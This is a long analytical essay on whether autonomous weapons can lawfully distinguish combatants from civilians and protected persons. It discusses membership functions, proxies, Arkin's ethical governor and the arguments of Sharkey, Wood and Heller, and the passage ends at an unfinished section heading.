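# Classifying people as combatants, civilians or members of protected groups: what an autonomous system can and cannot observe

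## Membership functions and the legal categories they would have to apply

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, allows soldiers to attack some people and requires them to spare others. A person's status depends on whether they belong to an army, what they do for an armed group, whether they are fighting at that moment, and whether they have surrendered. The duty to tell people apart in this way before attacking is called *distinction*. Humans have made most of these judgments, but for more than a decade governments have been discussing in Geneva what to do about weapons that select their own targets. Much of the disagreement is about how many of the legally relevant facts a sensor or database can supply.

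Suppose a villager in a country at civil war cooks for an armed group camped outside his village. He carries food to the camp most days, and sometimes he also carries a rifle. A government drone films him on the path. May the government's forces attack him?

Cooking for an armed group does not by itself suggest that a man has lost his civilian status. The *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) interprets the rules, treats feeding an armed force as part of the general war effort, even where the force could not fight without it. It also treats someone who only supports an armed group as a civilian. If the same man had enlisted as a cook in a regular state army, the enemy could lawfully attack him even while he was cooking, because members of regular forces are not civilians, whatever job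 they do.

The rifle is harder to interpret. He may carry it for protection against bandits. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, notes that civilians in failed states and civil wars often need to go armed. He may have joined one ambush last spring, in which case he lost his protection during the ambush and regained it afterward. Or the group may rely on him to fight whenever it fights, which makes him a lawful target for as long as he keeps that role, even on days when he only cooks.

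The drone's film shows only a man, a pot, a rifle and a path. To classify him, a machine would need to determine whom he cooks for and whether that group is a party to an armed conflict, what the rifle is for, whether he has fought before and in what role, what he is doing now, and whether he is wounded or trying to surrender.

### Three forms of a membership function

A membership function is a rule that takes what an observer knows about a person and returns an answer about whether that person belongs to a group. The answer can be a verdict, a degree of membership or a probability, and these are easy to confuse.

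The simplest membership function returns yes or no. If X is the set of people in view and F is the set of fighters among them, the function is f: X → {0, 1}, where f(x) = 1 if person x is in F and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

A fuzzy membership function, μ: X → [0, 1], gives the degree to which each element of X belongs to a class. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965 for classes without a sharp boundary, such as tall men. A man of 1.95 metres might belong to that class to degree 1 and a man of 1.80 metres to degree 0.6. The 0.6 means that the word "tall" fits the shorter man only partly, even if his height is known exactly.

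A probability also lies between 0 and 1, so it is easily confused with a degree of membership. It has the form p(x) = P(x ∈ F | e), where e is the evidence, and it measures uncertainty about whether x belongs to F, a question that has a definite answer. Two observers with different evidence can rightly assign different probabilities to the same man belonging to F.

Saying that a cook is 80% likely to be a fighter means that he either is one or is not, and that the evidence suggests he is. If the figure is sound, about eighty of every hundred men with the same evidence against them are fighters and the rest are civilians, so an army that attacked all hundred would kill about twenty civilians. Better evidence would push the figure for each man towards 0% or 100%.

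"He is a fighter to degree 0.8" describes how far a man fits the category, not how likely he is to belong to it. It might express that he spends four days in five on fighting tasks and one on cooking, and the figure would stay at 0.8 even if every fact about him were known. A hundred such men would all be mostly fighters, with no hidden civilians among them, so the number of civilians an attack on them would kill can't be determined until someone decides where the category stops. The arithmetic also differs from that of probability. In Zadeh's scheme, the degree to which this man is *not* a fighter is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the degree to which he is both a fighter and not a fighter is the smaller of the two numbers, again 0.2, whereas the probability that he is both is zero.

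The ICRC treats civilians, state forces and organised armed groups as mutually exclusive categories. It has to, because an attack on a cook, for example, is either lawful at a given moment or unlawful. Fuzzy membership still has some appeal as a description of village life in a civil war, where people may have what the ICRC calls "various degrees of affiliation" with armed groups, through choice, forced recruitment, clan or family.

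Someone must choose a cut-off to turn a degree of membership or a probability into a classification. Moving the cut-off on a probability from 0.8 to 0.95 changes how often the system makes mistakes, and in which direction, but not the definition of a fighter. Moving the cut-off on a degree of membership does change that definition, so an engineer who does it in a settings file is making law without meaning to. How much doubt an attacker may lawfully tolerate is disputed.

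Because people gain and lose protection within minutes, the function must take a time as well as a person, f(x, t), and the classification has to be right at the moment of the strike. A classification that was correct when the cook left the camp may be wrong by the time he reaches the village.

People disagree about whether anyone can write down a membership function for these legal categories. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, holds that the legal definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" call for judgements of context and value, and that they "resist being entirely reduced to a quantitative formula". A yes-or-no function must exist in a limited sense, because a court could in principle rule on every person at every moment. But it is unresolved whether anyone can compute that function, or approximate it well enough,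 from the inputs a machine will have.

### Criterion, proxy and reading

A system's inputs are only indirect evidence of the facts that determine a person's legal category. The *criterion* is the fact that makes someone a member of the group, such as a cook's lasting fighting role. A camera cannot record a role, so the system uses a *proxy*, an observable feature that stands in for the criterion, such as carrying a rifle near a known camp. The system must infer even the proxy from a *reading*, such as pixels, a heat signature or a radio signal, which software matches to the pattern "rifle".

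The software can misjudge whether the proxy is present. If a man is carrying a long-handled ladle, for example, it might label the ladle a rifle. *Bombs, Bots* describes a hypothetical drone that mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols.

Errors can also occur when the proxy is present but the criterion is not met, and a better camera would not prevent them. For example, the software may correctly identify a rifle carried by a man who is guarding goats.

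Machine learning can create a mismatch directly between the legal criterion and the sensor readings used to apply it. A model trained on analysts' past verdicts may link those readings to the label "fighter" without any proxy that a person could name, and it will also learn the analysts' mistakes. If the analysts tended to label men on motorcycles as fighters, the model may treat riding a motorcycle as evidence of being a fighter, even though nobody decided that it should.

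A system that identifies fighters by whether they carry rifles can be wrong about most of the people it flags, even if it detects every rifle correctly. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 adults, 50 are fighters. On a given day, 90% of the fighters (45 people) and 20% of the 950 civilians (190 people) carry a rifle. A system with perfect vision that flags everyone with a rifle will flag 235 people, of whom 45, or 19%, are fighters. A system that misses one rifle in twenty and mistakenly sees a rifle on 2% of unarmed people will flag about 239 people, of whom 18% are fighters. Perfect vision improves the accuracy of the flags by only about one percentage point because nearly all the error comes from the choice of proxy. Sensor quality would matter much more with a tighter proxy, or in a place where few civilians carry guns.

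The ICRC makes a similar distinction when it lists what a weapon's performance depends on. It separates whether the pattern the weapon looks for fits the legal definition of a military objective from how accurately the sensor detects that pattern. The list also includes the reliability of the software and the accuracy of the strike. A manufacturer's accuracy figure usually concerns the sensor and the software, so even an excellent figure doesn't establish whether the people the system selects may lawfully be attacked.

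### The legal categories

The categories come from several treaties. The most important here is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers international armed conflicts. Not every state has joined it. Turkey, for example, stated for the record during the 2026 talks on autonomous weapons that it is not a party.

**Combatants** are members of the armed forces of a party to the conflict, apart from medical and religious personnel. They may lawfully fight, and their enemies may lawfully attack them. The Protocol defines the armed forces broadly as all organised forces, groups and units under a command responsible to that party. In the ICRC's view, militia members who wear no distinctive sign and hide their weapons may lose prisoner-of-war status, but breaking these rules does not make them civilians. The one small exception to the requirement of organisation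 is the *levée en masse*, in which the inhabitants of a territory spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader.

Article 50 of the Protocol defines **civilians** only negatively, as people who do not belong to the armed forces or to a *levée en masse*. Civilians share no uniform, task or behaviour that a system could detect, so it can classify people as civilians only by failing to establish that they belong to one of these groups.

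Article 50 of the Protocol addresses that failure with a presumption: "in case of doubt whether a person is a civilian ..." A membership function that follows this rule must return "civilian" unless the evidence justifies the other answer. The Protocol's presumption covers doubt about whether someone is a civilian. The ICRC extends it to doubt about whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, and adds that attackers must take all feasible precautions in finding out.

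**Direct participation in hostilities** removes a civilian's protection from attack but not their civilian status. Civilians are immune from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties do not define "direct part in hostilities". The ICRC tests each act by its likely harm, how directly it causes that harm, and whether it is designed to help one side against the other. This category covers someone who farms by day and fights at night, and it accounts for much of the difficulty in classifying the cook.

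Article 41 protects **persons *hors de combat*** (out of the fight), meaning anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend himself because of unconsciousness, wounds or sickness, provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also protects anyone who "should be recognized" as *hors de combat*, so an attacker who fails to notice has no automatic excuse. *Bombs, Bots* stresses how much depends on the attacker's position. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a man screaming, while a pilot overhead cannot, and the law judges each by the information reasonably available to him.

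Medical and religious personnel, such as army doctors and chaplains, are the clearest example of members of the armed forces who are not lawful targets. They are protected from attack even when they serve in uniform on a military base.

All of these categories except the civilian are exceptions to a rule, and several are exceptions to other exceptions. A soldier is a lawful target unless he is a medic or wounded, but a wounded soldier who starts shooting again becomes a target again. A classifier that determined only whether someone was a soldier would get the easy part right but miss these exceptions.

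The type of conflict also matters. An international armed conflict is between states, while a non-international one is between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups. In both, domestic law determines who belongs to state forces, and members usually wear uniforms and insignia. Armed groups seldom enrol anyone formally, and their fighters have no legal privilege to fight. The treaties on non-international conflict use the terms "civilian" and "organized armed group" without defining them. The ICRC fills the gap by asking whether a person has a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that involves direct participation in hostilities. It applies the presumption of civilian protection in both types of conflict.

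The ICRC's reading is influential but not legally binding. It came out of five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts, and the ICRC says it does not necessarily reflect a unanimous or majority view among them. A state that defined membership of an armed group more broadly would write a different function, which could classify the group's cook as a fighter on the same facts that make him a civilian under the ICRC's reading.

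*Bombs, Bots* draws the line between the two types of conflict differently. In discussing machines, it calls conflicts "international" when the forces wear distinctive dress and "non-international" when fighters are hard to tell from civilians. The article concedes that this does not match every real war, since some fighters in wars between states wear no uniform and some rebel armies do. The shortcut makes sense for an engineer, who cares about what a machine can observe. But a system permitted to operate "in international conflicts" could still encounter fighters in civilian clothes.

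### Three meanings of "protected group"

The phrase "protected group" turns up in three bodies of law, and it means something different in each.

In the law of war, a protected group is a set of people whom the parties may not attack, such as civilians, the wounded, prisoners or medics. To comply, an attacker has to classify people as members or non-members of these groups. Membership mostly depends on what people do or on their condition, and it can change within hours.

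The Genocide Convention of 1948 protects national, ethnical, racial and religious groups against anyone who sets out to destroy them. People usually belong to such a group for life or for a long time, and membership does not affect whether they are lawful targets.

In anti-discrimination law, a "protected group" is a group of people who share a characteristic, such as sex, race, religion, age or disability, and whom employers, officials and others may not treat worse because of it. Classifying people by such a characteristic is itself suspect under this law. The law of war has a related rule against "adverse distinction", which means unfavourable treatment on grounds such as race, religion or sex.

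One system can raise problems under all three meanings of "protected", so the word alone doesn't identify which problem is at issue. Software that rates a person as more likely to be a fighter because he is a young man of a certain ethnic group may kill a civilian, whom the law of war protects. It also relies on a proxy that anti-discrimination law would forbid an employer to use. If those in command intend to destroy the ethnic group as such, they can use the same output to commit genocide.

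### Five candidate criteria

Proposed rules for classifying people tend to rely on one of five kinds of fact. Some of these are criteria in one body of law but only proxies in another.

| Candidate | What it is | Who would know it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What a person does, and to what end | Anyone watching at the time would know the act; the person, and perhaps his companions, would know the purpose |
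| Clothing | Uniform, insignia, emblem, or the lack of them | Anyone with a clear view |
| Contract | Enlistment, employment or an assigned role | The person and the organisation; outsiders only through records, informants or inference |
| Belief | Religious faith, political conviction or allegiance | The person; others only through what he says and does |
| Genetics | Descent, or inherited traits | A laboratory with a sample; relatives in part; the person himself perhaps not at all |

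The drone can observe the cook's clothing and a few minutes of his behaviour. If the armed group keeps a list of its members, his contract might be found in a captured notebook or mentioned in an intercepted call. The drone cannot observe his beliefs or ancestry, but neither is relevant to whether he has a fighting role.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Law and diplomacy distinguish between a machine that applies a membership function and then fires, and one that applies it and reports the result to a person.

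An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once a person has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human input. The US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch all use some version of this definition, and *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls it the standard view. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC applies it to mines, some loitering munitions (which circle over an area until a target appears) and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. Each of these weapons uses sensors to measure heat, shape, movement or weight, and strikes when the measurements match a general "target profile", which is a set of proxies fixed in advance.

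A *decision-support system* is software that helps people decide, for example by recommending targets, but leaves the decision to attack with them. The ICRC's position paper does not cover these systems. They raise many of the same questions about classification, because the recommendation "probable fighter" rests on the same proxies whether a person or a machine acts on it. With a decision-support system, though, a person still has a chance to question the recommendation before an attack.

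The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular person or object that will trigger it, and probably will not know it in advance. The ICRC concludes that the attack legally begins when the weapon is activated, and that the commander must by then have judged the lawfulness of every strike it might make, throughout its area and period of operation. *Bombs, Bots* reaches very different conclusions about what such weapons may do, but it also starts from the premise that only people can attack, while a machine executes a process. On both accounts, the commander who activates the weapon is answerable for its membership function.

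States came close to a common definition of autonomous weapons in early September 2026, when an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed on a non-binding text. According to Lundgren and Wood, its definition largely follows the American one but covers only systems capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life. They find that too broad, since a weapon built to destroy equipment can kill someone with falling debris. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained that states had diluted the text in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability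 were dropped. A commander would most want to know about these properties in a membership function.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of the group clarified that a system falls within the definition if the people planning an attack give it a category of targets and leave it to determine which objects belong to that category. The chair distinguished this from cases where the planners themselves have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. Sorting the members of a class from everything else is therefore close to the centre of what states now mean by an autonomous weapon.

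No binding rule has followed yet. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that at the treaty's review conference in November 2026, states gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, but did not give it a mandate to negotiate a treaty. There are three competing positions on how any future instrument should cover the classification of people.

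One view is that machines can classify people well enough for some settings. *Bombs, Bots* argues that the principle of distinction applies to attacks, not weapons, that software can already recognise uniforms and gestures of surrender, and that commanders should judge each deployment by its likely effects.

Some organizations hold that no machine should classify people as targets at all. Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language that would prohibit any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents a person.

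The middle position would let machines recognize only things whose legal status is both visible and stable. For the ICRC, this means only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. More permissive versions also include uniforms and the signs that mark people as protected.

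## The case that a machine can classify people well enough

Supporters of this view compare the machine with the soldiers who would otherwise classify people, and who are often tired, frightened or angry. They do not claim that the machine would always be correct. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin is convinced that robots can behave better in battle than human soldiers can, though he does not expect them to be perfect, and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

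Most of Arkin's reasons concern the conditions under which soldiers decide. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A robot can wait, because its commander can accept losing it. Robots also have no fear or anger, and they need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988. Arkin expects robots to carry sensors that people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and to combine information from many sources faster than a person could.

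Better sensors help a machine recognize a rifle, but not judge whether the person carrying it is a combatant. The ability to wait is more useful, because ten minutes of a person's conduct are better evidence than ten seconds. An army that risks only equipment by waiting can also demand stronger evidence before it fires. It is less certain that commanders would accept losing the equipment, especially if nearby soldiers depend on the robot for protection.

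### The ethical governor

Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology turned this idea into a design, the *ethical governor*, and built a prototype in 2009. They named it after the governor that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. The ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It can block an attack, or change the weapon and the point of release, but it cannot start an attack.

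If the response that the robot's control software proposes is in the set of unethical lethal responses, the governor replaces it with the "null response", which means that the robot does not fire.

In this scheme, the robot's perception system assigns each candidate target a class p, such as "combatant" or "noncombatant", and a certainty λ for that label. Before the mission, the military sets a minimum certainty τ for each class. A candidate is eligible for attack only if p is a class that the robot may attack and λ is at least τ.

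Suppose the perception system returns (combatant, 0.85) for the cook with the rifle. He is an eligible target if the threshold for combatants is 0.8, but not if it is 0.95, in which case the robot might circle round for a better view to raise its certainty. One merit of the scheme is that someone has to write the threshold down. But the governor cannot check whether λ, the reported certainty, is accurate. If only 60 of every 100 people labelled "combatant" with a certainty of 0.95 really are combatants, the threshold protects civilians far less than it appears to.

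When a target passes the threshold, the governor first checks the prohibitions. Some come from the laws of war and stay in the robot's long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission. Others come from the rules of engagement, the orders on the use of force for a particular mission. Each prohibition is a logical formula, and the governor stops the attack if any of them is true. The one protecting cultural property, for example, is true when the target is "discriminated" (identified as a legitimate kind of target) and is close to a cultural landmark.

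The governor then checks for obligations. Even if nothing forbids an attack, the governor blocks it unless at least one active rule, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, requires it. This is stricter than the law of war, which allows soldiers to attack combatants but does not oblige them to.

The last check is proportionality. The software searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to anyone else. It then compares that harm with a table of what is acceptable at five levels of military necessity. The table allows no collateral damage at the lowest level and high collateral damage at the highest. The designers chose these values for illustration only.

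### A funeral in a kill zone

The designers demonstrated the governor in a simulation. An unmanned aircraft follows a set route, armed with missiles and 500-pound bombs. It may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two "kill zones". One zone contains a cemetery, where a group of enemy soldiers is attending a funeral. The simulation then runs as follows:

1. The control software proposes an attack. The designers had set it to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop.
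2. A module called the evidence generator records four statements about the target: it is within a kill zone, it is discriminated, it is near a cultural landmark, and it is a "muster", or gathering of troops.
3. The governor retrieves the active prohibitions and tests them against these statements. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on attacking cultural property is true.
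4. The governor blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible. The aircraft continues its mission.

The simulation supplies the statement "target is discriminated" as an input, and that statement establishes who the people in the cemetery are. The demonstration does not address how an aircraft could tell soldiers at a graveside from a bereaved family.

If the perception system mislabelled such a family as a muster, the rule about cultural property would protect them in the cemetery, but only by luck. If they gathered in an open field, no landmark would protect them, and the mission's orders might require an attack. The proportionality check would not help either, because it would count them as enemy casualties rather than collateral damage.

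In a second scenario, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor searches until it finds a weapon release position that spares both buildings, although the people in the taxi may die. The governor solves the geometric problem, but the simulation again identifies the convoy as the enemy's.

### The back-end objection

The designers acknowledge a major assumption in their research, that a machine can discriminate between targets accurately and measure its own uncertainty despite the confusion of battle. They believe this will eventually be possible. Arkin also lists developing better software for telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

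In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2012) treats this omission as decisive. He calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody has yet developed. He writes that it has no sensors of its own and cannot distinguish between a combatant and a noncombatant, or even between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". Spiegel (2024) similarly argues in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that the robot has to classify each case correctly before any coded rule can apply to it.

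Sharkey overstates his case when he says that the governor has no inference engine, since the prototype contained a small logic interpreter. But the interpreter only draws conclusions from the statements it receives, so his objection largely stands. He also separates an "easy" proportionality problem, choosing the weapon that does the least harm, from the "hard" one of deciding whether the military gain justifies the harm. The governor solves a version of the easy problem, while people solve the hard one in advance when they fill in the table.

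The design shows that engineers can write at least some of the laws of war as explicit rules, use those rules to block attacks that the rest of the machine would carry out, and make inaction the default. It also records which rule stopped an attack, whereas a soldier's conscience leaves no such record. These features would be useful in a robot with a good classifier, but they are not evidence that a good classifier exists.

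More recent work has begun to test the missing part. DARPA (2024), the US military's research agency, announced seven contracts to develop ways of measuring whether autonomous systems are ready for ethically difficult missions. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes work under one DARPA contract to run a weapon through many simulated variants of a mission and score the results. In the paper's example, 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher scores mean it improves on that minimum.

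Their plan includes measuring "target sensing", which the 2009 demonstration left out. But their example mission is the old convoy scenario, and the aircraft has again already "discriminated" the convoy when the problem begins. A simulator can count classification errors because its programmers know who every simulated person is. The count will apply to a real village only if the simulated civilians carry rifles, gather in groups and run away about as often as real ones do.

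### Judging the attack instead of the weapon

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Nathan Wood, who works on military ethics at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that critics are wrong to apply the rule of distinction to the weapon itself. Armies may lawfully use bombs that cannot tell people apart, because the duty to distinguish falls on the people who choose where and when to drop them. Wood applies the same reasoning to weapons with poor classifiers, so his case does not depend on a better classifier being built. The commander has to know what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and whether its weaknesses would put civilians at risk in a particular place.

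Some anti-tank weapons detect heavy vehicles by their sound or ground vibration, and may mistake a bulldozer or a tractor for a tank. Wood argues that this makes them unsuitable in some places and acceptable in others. The same applies to weapons aimed at people. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of civilians as combatants would, on average, flag 20 in a market with 1,000 civilians, and none on a stretch of front that every civilian has left. The accuracy a classifier needs therefore depends on where it is used. But this argument assumes that commanders know the error rate under local conditions and roughly how many civilians are present.

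Uniforms make combatants easier to identify. Even Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy* (2012), concedes that if all enemy combatants wore clearly marked uniforms, the problems might not differ much from those of ordinary bombardment.

### How much mind-reading the law requires

Many critics say a machine cannot classify people because it cannot understand their intentions. Human Rights Watch has argued that telling targets from civilians depends on assessing what people intend, which takes an understanding of their emotions. Wood replies that the law requires much less of this understanding than critics suppose, as does the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023).

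Proponents' clearest example is surrender, because the intention to surrender counts only when a combatant expresses it clearly, for example by laying down his weapon and raising his hands. A combatant who has privately decided to give up but shows no sign of it remains a lawful target. If he gives a recognised signal, the enemy must spare him even if they suspect a trick. So the machine's task is to recognise a small set of actions.

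Critics object that some people fake surrender in order to attack, so a machine would have to judge whether a surrender is sincere. Heller points out that human soldiers are not good at this either. If they were, he argues, people would have stopped faking surrender long ago, because it usually requires them to put down their weapons in front of the enemy. The best evidence of a false surrender is an action, such as reaching for the weapon again, and a machine could wait for that action because it would not be risking its own life.

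Wounded soldiers are harder to identify, because they may give no signal. The law makes allowance for a pilot who cannot hear a wounded man, and Wood extends this allowance to machines. But he accepts that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. An autonomous weapon therefore needs at least a basic ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or its users must restrict it, for instance to a single strike, so that it never has to make that judgement.

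Heller extends the argument to civilians who take part in the fighting. He notes that the Red Cross's test of whether an act is designed to help one side concerns the act's purpose, not the person's state of mind. A civilian who fires at soldiers, marks targets for an attack or delivers ammunition to the front line loses protection regardless of motive.

This is a good answer to the claim that machines must read minds, but an objective fact may not be visible. Whether a man is delivering ammunition to the front depends on what is in the crate and who will receive it, and a camera may show neither. Heller's evidence about machines is mostly about recognising objects. He cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people, and another that identifies certain types of gun with nearly 95% certainty. Clear photographs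 of clothes for sale are much easier to classify than muddy uniforms seen from the air.

Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. It feared that a machine would identify two armed people and a third charging towards it. Heller replies that recognising a toy gun is an object recognition task, and that if the mother shouts "put your toys down", translation software may interpret her words better than a foreign soldier would. But he concedes that if the toys look real and she shouts nothing to identify them as toys, a person would be better at seeing that the children are playing. This concession is about what machines can do now, so better software might reduce the human advantage.

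Heller also concedes that machines will struggle with proportionality, which requires judging an attack's military advantage and whether the civilian harm would be excessive in comparison, but he doubts that soldiers do this any better. His standard throughout is whether a machine can follow the law at least as well as soldiers do, and he uses psychological research on human error to argue that one eventually will.

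### Holding fire until someone fights

Wood agrees that in wars where fighters dress like everyone else, a machine will probably be unable to pick them out while nobody is fighting. He adds that soldiers have the same problem, and that the presumption of civilian status already requires them to hold their fire. A machine could follow the same policy by checking whether a person is armed and, if so, whether he is using the weapon in a way that makes him a target, such as aiming it at friendly troops or protected people.

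Wood presents this as a deliberately narrow test, and it misses many lawful targets. Lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone and people who bury roadside bombs can be taking a direct part in hostilities without pointing a gun at anyone. The machine would not attack any of them, or any fighter who was asleep or cooking. Because the test is so narrow, Wood expects the machine would rarely attack anyone the law protects.

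Under this policy, the membership function no longer has to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group. It only has to detect a few kinds of violent act, which a camera can sometimes see. Mistakes remain possible, since a villager shooting at bandits who wear civilian clothes may look exactly like a fighter attacking civilians. The policy also may not satisfy an army fighting insurgents for long, because the army wants to find the person laying a bomb before it goes off and would have a weapon that doesn't target him.

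### Mops, rifles and a bomb

Wood also considers a weapon that makes mistakes. Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, next to an office building with a few dozen workers. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, are usually inside the centre with the soldiers. Wood stipulates that destroying the centre would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can choose between two weapons.

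A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building, including all five to ten civilians, and would pose a small risk to the offices next door. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises combat dress with high reliability and carried weapons with medium reliability. The commander knows in advance that the drone would kill every soldier and, because it mistakes mops for rifles, would probably also shoot three to five civilians.

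Wood concludes that the commander must use the drone. The law requires attackers to choose the means that will do the least harm to civilians, so using the bomb would be illegal unless the army had a pressing need to save the drone for another mission.

One could object that the bomb kills a cleaner because she is near a target, whereas the drone selects her as a target and shoots her. Wood answers that the drone can't have broken the law, since in his view only people can attack, and that the commander has directed a weapon at a military objective with the same intention in both cases. He argues that if the drone's poor ability to distinguish people made its use unlawful, using the bomb would be worse, since a bomb cannot distinguish them at all.

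He is right about the commander's intention, since the cleaner's death does not help the commander in either case. Some scholars would condemn both weapons, and Wood says that the International Criminal Court would too, because the bomb is certain to kill the civilians along with the soldiers. He rejects that view, arguing that it would reward armies for taking human shields.

Wood's argument depends, however, on treating the command centre as the thing under attack. That is true of the bomb, which destroys the building, but the drone leaves the building standing and shoots the people in it one at a time. A civilian who works in a military building is still a civilian. A cruder drone with no classifier, which shoots everyone it finds inside, would kill the same five to ten civilians as the bomb, and the commander would have sent it to the same command centre with the same intention. Wood's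 reasoning implies that this drone would be no worse than the bomb, yet shooting cleaners and secretaries one after another looks very much like an attack on civilians. Expected misidentification is therefore not simply another form of incidental harm, even when the number of deaths is the same.

The comparison with a bomb also makes the drone's classification look better than it is. If the drone shoots three of five civilians, or five of ten, its error rate on civilians is 50% to 60%. That is poor classification, even though the bomb's rate is 100%. A raid by soldiers, which the example leaves out, might do better than either.

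Wood says that the drone will kill every soldier because it recognises their combat dress. The weapon-detection software therefore does not increase the number of soldiers killed, but it endangers civilians by misidentifying mops as rifles. If the commander can switch it off, the drone should kill the same soldiers and spare most or all of the civilians. The duty to take every feasible precaution, which Wood relies on, would then rule out the attack as he describes it.

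He could repair the example by putting some soldiers in civilian clothes, so that only the search for weapons would find them. The commander would then have to choose between missing those soldiers and shooting some cleaners. If the law treated the cleaners' deaths as purely incidental, a valuable enough target could justify almost any error rate. If it treated every foreseen mistake as a violation, it would forbid a weapon that kills fewer civilians than the lawful alternative. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets can avoid both results, provided it covers each person the drone may shoot and not just the building. A commander could then defend the errors that remained after every practical check, but not those that different settings would have prevented.

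## The case that a machine should not classify people as targets

Opponents of weapons that target people make two claims, which they often conflate. The first is that nobody can encode the legal categories well enough for a machine to apply them. A better classifier might prove this wrong. The second is that an army should not kill people because they match a profile, and this objection would apply even to a classifier that never made a mistake.

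The two claims also support different rules. Someone who accepts only the first could let a machine attack people wherever it classifies them reliably, such as along a trench line held by uniformed soldiers, but the second claim rules out even those attacks.

### Sensing, definition and common sense

The best-known version of the first claim is Sharkey's 2012 argument that robots lack three things they would need to comply with the rule of distinction.

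The first was adequate sensing. He wrote that cameras, lasers and infrared sensors might establish that something was human, but not much more. Laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. He cited the Harpy as an example of how crudely weapons discriminated. This Israeli munition circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. It cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

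Sharkey's second objection was that machines lack a usable definition of "civilian". A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down in full detail, but he argued that no such procedure exists for identifying civilians. In his reading, the Geneva Convention of 1949 relies on common sense, and the Protocol of 1977 defines civilians only by what they are not.

The third was common sense and awareness of what is going on in a battle. Sharkey expected machines to achieve limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in a reasonable time.

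The argument about sensing is now the most outdated. A few months after the article appeared, a neural network called AlexNet won the main international contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and machine vision has improved greatly since. Software can now follow people through moving video, pick out what they are carrying and recognise their posture. Smoke, distance and hoods still make this harder, but a machine can now detect much more than whether something is human.

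The objection that machines lack common sense has also become weaker. General-purpose AI models that accept both pictures and text can describe a scene and suggest what is happening in it, for example that an armed man walking behind forty goats is probably guarding them. They still make mistakes that no person would make, and a small drone may not be able to carry the hardware the best ones need. Sharkey allowed that some unforeseen advance might change his mind on this point, and it would now be hard to deny that there has been one.

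Neither advance supplies the missing definition.

### Programming "not a combatant"

A negative definition, taken literally, is easy to program. If c(x) = 1 for every combatant and 0 for everyone else, then 1 − c(x) = 1 for everyone who is not a combatant.

The difficulty is that membership of an army or an armed group depends on who answers to whom and on what others expect of a person. A sharper camera would reveal neither, so the definitional argument does not depend on sensor quality.

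Defining civilians negatively, as people who are not combatants, causes a separate problem for a machine that learns from examples. The soldiers of one army look fairly alike, but civilians include beekeepers in veils, firefighters in breathing masks and hunters in camouflage, and nobody can collect pictures of every kind. A standard classifier with two possible answers divides 100% of the probability between them, so it will label even a person who resembles nothing in its training data, sometimes with great confidence. Engineers can add a third answer, "unfamiliar", and the law already requires that people who receive it be treated as civilians. This might protect the beekeeper, but it would do less for the hunter, whose camouflage resembles a soldier's uniform.

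### Who labels the examples

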